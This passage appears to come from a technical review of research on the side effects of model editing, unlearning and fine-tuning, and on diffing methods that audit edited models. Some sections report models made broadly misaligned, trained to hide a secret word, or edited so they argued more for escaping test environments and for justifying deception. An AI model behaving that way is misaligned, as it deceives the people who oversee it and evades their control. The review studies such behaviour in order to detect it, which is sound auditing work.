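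The experiment also lacks a control that freezes random components. Freezing these might protect the second task too, because random edges matter a lot in these models. When Li and colleagues corrupted the 400 selected edges, performance fell by 79% to 86%, but corrupting 400 random edges still cut it by 44% to 67%. They also don't report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task. If these models learned less, they would also have forgotten less, whichever components were frozen.

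### Changed activations and changed weights

Freezing a component's weights doesn't fix its output. Suppose a channel, one output dimension of a layer, has weights $w$ and receives the input $a$. If training changes both, its output changes by

$$\Delta w\cdot a \;+\; w\cdot\Delta a \;+\; \Delta w\cdot\Delta a$$

Freezing the channel removes the first and third terms but not the second, which comes from changes in earlier layers.

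The second term seems to matter in practice. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version specialised in mathematics. They selected the 1% of channels (17,505) whose activations differed most when both models were given the same questions, and the 1% whose weights differed most. Only 3.8% to 5.6% of the channels were in both groups, depending on the language and subject of the questions. Two random selections would share 1%, so the groups are related, but a developer who selected channels by weight change would miss about 95% of those whose activations changed most.

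Li and colleagues similarly found that the layers whose attention patterns changed most during fine-tuning were often not those with the most important edges.

The channels also depended more on language than on subject. Mathematics and science shared 68% of their channels in English and 81% in Arabic, but English and Arabic mathematics shared only 25%. Jin and colleagues call the channels for different abilities "naturally disentangled", but 25% is far above the 1% expected by chance. Some of the overlap may arise because they rank channels by absolute difference, so a channel with large outputs can rank highly for any kind of question.

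### Training more often on the nearest facts

The best evidence that protecting similar items helps comes from unlearning. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make Llama3-8B-Instruct forget facts about famous people, such as Stephen King, while rewarding correct answers on a retain set. Retain examples closer to the forget set in the model's representations lost more accuracy, so they developed adaptive neighbourhood sampling, which draws the closest examples more often.

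The method measures how far an example's representation $h$ is from the forget set by

$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the forget set's representations and $\Sigma$ their covariance. Dividing by the covariance discounts directions in which the forget set itself varies widely. Xu and colleagues chose this distance because it best separated forget examples from retain examples, not because it best predicted damage.

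They then rank the retain examples by distance and give each the weight

$$1 + \beta\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the size of the retain set, $\alpha$ the share of it that gets extra weight and $\beta$ the strength of the preference. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 3$, the closest example is about four times as likely to be drawn as a distant one. The closest tenth of the retain set then supplies about 22% of the draws instead of 10%.

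Without these weights, the method draws retain examples uniformly at random. This provides the control missing from Li and colleagues' experiment and takes practically the same compute. The table shows overlap with the correct answers under two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO.

| Algorithm | Retain examples drawn | Forgotten facts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 76.9 | 87.6 |
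| PPO | Uniformly | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| PPO | Nearest more often | 23.7 | 67.7 |
| GRPO | Uniformly | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| GRPO | Nearest more often | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Favouring the nearest examples prevented about a quarter of the damage to neighbouring facts, and the model forgot roughly as much overall. However, the forgotten facts became easier to extract with adversarial prompts. The score on those prompts (lower is better) rose from 26.8 to 32.5 with PPO and from 31.5 to 34.0 with GRPO. Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison, so it isn't clear how much the differences vary by chance.

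On a subset of the data, the ranking of retain examples by distance stayed almost the same throughout training, with a rank correlation of 0.998. A developer can therefore compute the distances once, before unlearning, at least with this method.

The benefit of protecting similar items may depend on the rest of the method. Choosing the nearest images did little to protect the retained images in Dolgova and Stich's Local Teacher Distillation, which already trains on the whole retain set.

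Protecting neighbours too early can increase the damage. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes a two-stage method for image unlearning. It reports that when the first stage held the loss fixed on the classes closest to the forget set as well as on distant ones, the model forgot less and its test accuracy on the close classes also fell. A likely reason is that the first stage has to separate the forget set from its neighbours, and the constraint obstructs this.

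Text embeddings can find neighbours with less computation. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) use a sentence encoder to select the retain questions closest to any forget question. They train one small assistant model on the forget set and these neighbours, and another on the neighbours alone. When the main model answers a question, their method subtracts the first assistant's logits and adds the second's. This matched or exceeded methods that use the full retain set, with a ninth of the retain examples. But the methods differ in much more than their choice of examples, so this result doesn't show that near neighbours work better than a random ninth of the retain set.

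### Choosing where forgotten activations go

Unlearning can also damage answers to harmless questions when the prompt merely mentions the removed topic. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the unlearning method RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then asked which pigment makes plants green. The model answered "chlorophyll", but it wrote "This is a saaaa" when the prompt began with a note about a biosecurity review.

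RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random vector. Ling and colleagues propose retain-anchored attraction, which pushes them towards activations the model produces for ordinary text. They store 5,000 such activations as anchors and train the model to move each forget-set activation towards its three closest anchors. A second loss keeps the next layer's activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

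General-knowledge questions were given both on their own and after a question about a hazardous topic. All the questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The RMU figures are averages over ten runs.

| Push on forget-set activations | Hazardous questions | General questions alone | General questions after a hazardous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.9% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
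| RMU | 27.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| Towards near anchors | 30.6% | 56.8% | 44.6% |
| Towards near anchors, a third stronger | 28.1% | 56.1% | 32.6% |
| Random direction perpendicular to the anchors | 28.5% | 57.3% | 24.0% |
| Away from the anchors | 29.3% | 57.2% | 25.9% |

The methods score almost the same on general questions but differ in the last column. At the standard strength, retain-anchored attraction beat RMU by 15 points in that column, but it also removed less hazardous knowledge. The stronger version removed about as much as RMU, and its advantage shrank to 3 points, while RMU's own results varied by about 2 points from run to run. It still beat the random direction by about 9 points. So the direction does matter, but much of the 15-point improvement over RMU seems to come from removing less hazardous knowledge.

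This comparison tests whether ordinary activations work as a destination. It doesn't test whether the destination has to be close, but two other experiments bear on that. When Ling and colleagues cut the number of anchors from 5,000 to 512, which generally left the nearest ones farther away, accuracy in the last column fell from 42% to 37%, with almost the same amount of forgetting. When they used an average of all the anchors as the target, the model still answered 47% of the hazardous questions correctly. Sending each activation to a few randomly chosen anchors would be a more direct test.

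### Sparing weights that retained data use

Some unlearning methods find the weights that matter most for the forget set, reset them, and retrain only those weights on the retain set. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, try to spare weights that retained examples also need. They score each weight $\theta_j$ by $|\theta_j g_j|$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss, once on the forget set and once on the retain set. The selection then uses

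$$\max\big(s_j^{\mathrm{forget}} - s_j^{\mathrm{retain}},\; 0\big)$$

instead of the forget score alone, and chooses about 30% of the parameters in both versions.

The test used a ResNet-18 image classifier that had to forget 5,000 of its 40,000 training images, chosen at random. Damage to similar items was measured on each forgotten image's nearest retained neighbour in the same class. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the model was than one retrained without the forgotten images.

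| Weights selected by | Nearest neighbours | All retained images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget score alone | 0.31 | 0.49 | 2.58 |
| Difference, 35,000 retained images scored | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| Difference, random 5,000 retained images scored | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The improvement for the neighbours is about 12 images out of 4,575, and the study reports only one result for each setting. The edit also did less damage to the neighbours than to the retained images as a whole, the opposite of what the similarity hypothesis predicts. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these neighbours resemble many other training images, so they are easy to relearn.

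The method computes its retain scores from all the retained images or a random sample of them, so it never specifically protects the nearest neighbours. The results therefore suggest that protecting random items can help similar ones. Scoring 5,000 near neighbours instead would show whether choosing items by similarity gives any further benefit.

### Projecting an edit away from preserved facts

AlphaEdit protects its sample of Wikipedia facts with a projection matrix $P$. The keys of these facts are concentrated in some directions of the edited layer's input space. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes how the method finds these directions, as the eigenvectors of the keys' second-moment matrix with the largest eigenvalues. If the columns of $U$ are these eigenvectors, the projection is

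$$P = I - UU^{\top}$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ removes its component in the crowded directions, so the update doesn't affect keys that lie entirely in those directions.

For a single edit, the leak to another key $k$ becomes $k^{\top}Pk_* / (k_*^{\top}Pk_*)$, with $P$ in place of ROME's $C^{-1}$. Suppose keys have three coordinates, the preserved keys span the first two, and the edited key is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The preserved key (1, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.8 with the edited key but a leak of 0. A fact outside the sample with the key (0, 0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.36, yet its leak is 1, so it receives the full change. The projection can therefore protect similar facts in the sample while exposing less similar facts outside it.

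This protection involves a trade-off, as in Huang and colleagues' limit for preserved neighbours. In this example, the projection shortens the edited key from 1 to 0.6, so the same edit needs an update two-thirds larger. Without that larger update, the edit is weaker. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* identifies this problem for edited keys that lie mostly in the crowded directions.

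Because the projection is only approximate, each edit slightly affects what the projection is meant to protect, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that these effects accumulate over a series of edits. The projection may not provide most of the protection, either. AlphaEdit also limits the size of its updates, and *FisherEdit* (2026) treats the projection, this limit and the threshold as three possible explanations for AlphaEdit's success.

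AlphaEdit preserves general abilities well. Suresh and Hariharan extended the series to 10,000 edits and found a gradual decline that varied between models but no sudden collapse. GPT-J recovered almost fully after a drop at 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit preserved facts close to the edited ones less well, both in this study and in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

To test directly whether protecting similar facts helps, a developer could build one projection from an edit's nearest neighbours and another from the same number of random facts, then compare the results. But the approach can't fully protect the most similar facts, which are the other facts about the edited subject. Doing so would remove almost all of the edited key and leave the method almost nothing to edit with.

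## Inspecting the edited model instead of forecasting

A developer who can't predict the damage from an edit can make the edit on a copy of the model and look at what changed. This detects damage rather than forecasting it, because it requires the edited model. It can keep the developer from releasing a damaged model, but it can't help them choose which of several edits to try.

Detection makes sense when an edit takes little compute and is easy to discard, as with a few ROME edits or a short fine-tuning run. It suits a long training run less well, because a bad result means repeating the run. Some forecasts, including those from the PreUnlearn auditor and matrix completion, also depend on finished edits.

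Once the edited model exists, it is hard to know what to test, because a benchmark covers only the abilities its designers thought of. Several research groups therefore compare the original and edited models on general text or varied prompts, and use the differences to decide what to test. Comparing the models' internals is called model diffing.

### Comparing features with a crosscoder

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi et al., 2025) describes a method that turns internal differences into a list of probable side effects. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, ideally represents one recognisable concept, such as chemical reactions.

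A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It reads the activations $a^{(b)}$ and $a^{(f)}$ that the original and the edited model produce for the same text, computes one shared list of feature strengths $z$, and reconstructs each activation with a separate dictionary:

$$\hat a^{(b)} = z D^{(b)}, \qquad \hat a^{(f)} = z D^{(f)}$$

Each feature therefore has one direction in the original model and another in the edited one. If its direction is long in the original model and close to zero in the edited one, the edit has probably removed the feature. For a finer measure, MNEME also leaves a feature out of the reconstruction and calculates how much of it is needed to repair the error in each model. If more is needed in the edited model, the edit has amplified the feature.

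The crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens of general web text or chat logs, so it doesn't need the data used for the edit. It finds roughly 100,000 features at one layer. A language model then reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly, describes what they have in common and shortens that to a label such as "chemistry" or "law". To check the results, Kassem and colleagues match the labels to subjects in MMLU or a harder version, MMLU-Pro, and compare the matched subjects with those in which the edited model lost accuracy.

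They tested the method on three kinds of edit: unlearning hazardous knowledge with RMU, fine-tuning on insecure code, and fine-tuning that weakens a chat model's safety training. The table shows the percentage of the damage that each method found. The two comparison methods are a random choice and a guess by GPT-4o, which lists the areas it associates with the edit.

| Model and edit | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
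|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning | 96 | 47 | 47 |
| Zephyr-7B, unlearning | 88 or 98 | 41 | 47 |
| Llama-3-8B, unlearning | 92 | 45 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, insecure code: lost knowledge | 63 or 92 | 46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, insecure code: harmful behaviour | 68 | 28 | 50 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten examples of total obedience | 82 | 37 | 49 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary instructions | 93 | 94 | 50 |

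Two cells each contain two numbers because the paper's reported results are inconsistent. For Zephyr, the text and the chart give different numbers. For lost knowledge after training on insecure code, the paper reports an accuracy of 92% and a recall of 63%, but it defines accuracy with the formula for recall, so the two should be equal.

That formula is also the main weakness of the evaluation. It measures how much of the real damage MNEME found but doesn't penalize false alarms, so a method that flagged everything would score 100%. For the unlearning tests, Kassem and colleagues don't report how many undamaged subjects MNEME flagged. With 100,000 features to match against 57 MMLU subjects, it could easily have flagged most of them. They do report precision on MMLU-Pro, but random guessing has a precision of 100% there, which is possible only if every subject it could pick counted as damaged.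 The F1 scores for the two Llama-2 tests imply the same. So the results can't show whether MNEME distinguishes damaged areas from intact ones.

The threshold for counting a drop as damage also matters. The tenth-largest drop in Zephyr was in jurisprudence, where accuracy fell from 73% to 70%, a difference of three questions out of 108 that could be chance.

GPT-4o's guess resembles a forecast from the meaning of the texts, and its low scores suggest that such a forecast misses more than half of the damage. But the most serious damage was easy to predict. In Llama-3-8B, which had unlearned hazardous biology among other things, the seven largest drops were all in subjects related to medicine or health. Professional medicine fell from 75% to 26%. The eighth-largest drop was in professional law, from 49% to 42%, and is unlikely to be noise because the subject has over 1,500 questions. One of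 Kassem and colleagues' example features is about legal codes and court cases, so a crosscoder may be able to find this less obvious kind of damage.

The test for harmful behaviour was also easier than a real search. Another language model matched the features to the evaluation prompts or to the misaligned model's own answers, so the researchers already knew what kind of harm to look for.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, where the differences between models are small. It reports no false positives, but its comparison of methods counts a false positive when a method finds no feature that can be shown to cause the new behaviour, which most people would call a miss. Its checks on unselected features are more relevant evidence. Those features consistently failed to change behaviour.

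### Reading the average activation difference

A much simpler comparison can reveal what a narrow fine-tuning run was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They computed the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations and averaged it separately for each of the first five tokens.

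They read the resulting vectors in two ways. First, they inserted a vector into a prompt that makes the model name whatever the vector represents. Between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training data, depending on the type of model. Second, they used the vector for steering. When they added it to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model promoted high-growth stocks.

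Minder and colleagues tested how useful these readouts are by giving them to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice in one area and were broadly misaligned, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The models had between one and 32 billion parameters. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Instead of the readouts, baseline agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts used for steering. Another model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5.

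| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With readouts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without readouts | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readouts clearly help, but the test measures whether an agent can identify what the training data were about, not whether it can find side effects. For the misaligned models, an agent could earn a grade of 2 by identifying the topic, such as medicine, without noticing that the model had become harmful in general. The 91% result is more useful to an outside auditor than to the developer who made the edit, because the developer already knows what the training data were about.

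The difference vector is itself a form of collateral damage, though. Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along this direction with the original model's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average difference. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, Gemma3-1B, replacing other directions was about as disruptive, so the effect on ordinary text is unclear. The likely explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards baking.

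A shift that affects every input works much like a steering vector. Similarity between the training data and a web text would not have predicted the shift, because it appeared even when the two were unrelated.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the signal. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 documents of false facts made the traces much weaker. In Llama-3.2-1B, the traces fell to the level of the baselines, but the model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Even with twice as much ordinary text, some relevant words remained in Qwen3-1.7B. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

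A weak trace is therefore not evidence of a safe edit. Developers often mix in earlier data to reduce forgetting, and this would also make the readout less informative. Minder and colleagues say they can't be sure that a model without the trace has no other problems.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) turns the activation difference directly into sentences. It uses two networks, one that describes an activation in words and another that reconstructs the activation from the description. Although the networks had trained only on single activations from the original models, their descriptions of differences named the secret word for most of the models in the word game. On misaligned models, the descriptions beat a baseline that sees only the models' answers but did worse than the best diffing methods.

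### Testing hypotheses about the models' answers

Looking inside the models may not be necessary to find changes in behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with an improved method in which a language model describes the differences. The two performed about equally well, and the language model's descriptions were typically more abstract. This doesn't contradict the agent experiment, where the task was to identify the training data, because a model's ordinary answers may contain little information about that data.

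Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe the most careful search based on answers alone in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They give the original and edited models the same prompts, grouped by similar topic. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ.

A second language model then tests the hypothesis on answers to new prompts. It rates each answer separately, with no label showing which model wrote it, from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the description of the original model. The ratings are used to compute an AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than one from the edited model. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless hypothesis and 1 for a perfect one.

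With 135 hypotheses, some would pass an ordinary significance test by luck. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\times 0.05$$

It accepts the hypotheses up to that rank, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%. If 41 hypotheses pass, about two may be flukes.

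The researchers checked that the method can find a known change by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a narcissist or a believer in Hinduism. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, even though none of the prompts were about it. They then examined three real changes: ten ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned Harry Potter, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the reasoning of the DeepSeek-R1 model. This last change, called distillation, is too broad to count as a targeted edit but is a useful comparison. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

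| Prompts | Hypotheses | Fact editing | Unlearning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about values and personality | 135 | 41 (0.63) | 0 | 108 (0.74) |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 37 (0.71) | 10 (0.59) | 25 (0.70) |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 15 | 13 (0.71) | 1 (0.58) | 13 (0.71) |

Ten fact edits had surprisingly wide effects. One changed the city where Abel Seyler died to Tirana, Albania, and another placed Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan. After the edits, the model often described entertainers as political prisoners, exiles or assassination victims, with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The hypothesis describing this pattern had an AUC of 0.88. The model also tended to answer personality statements with diagnoses and rating scales, perhaps because the edits used a question format.

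The unlearned model more often left sentences unfinished, gave vague answers or got facts wrong, for example about religious denominations. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The effects were mild, and the highest AUC was 0.64. The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected, but it also rejected harmful and deceptive behaviour more consistently and occasionally introduced Chinese government viewpoints.

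Pope and colleagues also report that the fact-edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception, but the evidence for this is weaker. One hypothesis was that the edited model more often argued for escaping the restricted environment in which developers test AI systems. It had an AUC of 0.58 on prompts about that topic and 0.49, no better than chance, on others. A hypothesis can also pass the test when only part of it is true. Most hypotheses combine several differences, so one that covers both rating scales and willingness to justify deception may pass because the rating scales alone are enough to tell the models apart. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't confirm every clause, so a developer should test the alarming parts separately.

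Still, the method found changes in how the model answered that a simpler test missed. After the edits to facts, the model's probability of agreeing with a statement about values or personality changed by only about 0.015 on average.

Rare failures are much harder to find this way. In Kassem and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave harmful answers to about 4.7% of evaluation prompts after training on insecure code. If the testing model recognises every harmful answer but can't tell the other answers apart, the AUC is $0.5 + 0.047/2$, or about 0.52. Testing even one hypothesis would then require about 3,700 ratings for an 80% chance of detecting this, according to the planning formula from Pope and colleagues, who used between 120 and 400. Prompts that draw out more harmful answers would help, but the developer would have to know which prompts those are.

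### Access, cost and false alarms

| | MNEME | Activation differences | Hypothesis search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Activations of both models | Activations of both models | Answers only |
| Main cost | Training a crosscoder on 200 million tokens and describing about 100,000 features | Running both models on the openings of 10,000 texts, plus an agent | 16,000 to 82,000 answers per set of prompts, plus about $0.09 per hypothesis |
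| False alarms | Not measured for unlearning, and not measurable in most other tests | Not reported separately | Limited to an expected 5% of accepted hypotheses |
| Result | Areas of knowledge or kinds of harm | Topic of the fine-tuning | Differences in behaviour |

Activation differences take the least computation, so they are a sensible first check after narrow fine-tuning. For the hypothesis search, testing all 200 hypotheses costs about $20 in fees at the average price for fact editing, plus the cost of generating the answers. This search is the only one of the three methods with an explicit limit on false alarms. It accepted no hypotheses about the unlearned model's values and personality, which is encouraging, but comparing a model with an identical copy would be a cleaner test. The number of accepted hypotheses also depends on the testing model. For the fact edits, the average fell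 from 29 to 14 and 17 with two other testing models.

Nobody has yet computed similarity scores for the edits in these studies, so we don't know whether the methods find damage that the scores would miss. The edits to facts would make a good test. Most of them concerned people, and so did many of the Wikipedia sentences, so the entertainers' names may have had keys close to those of the edited facts. If so, the leak or CLaRE could have flagged them in advance. But a score for pairs of facts could at most have shown that the entertainers were at risk, not that the model would describe them as Soviet dissidents.
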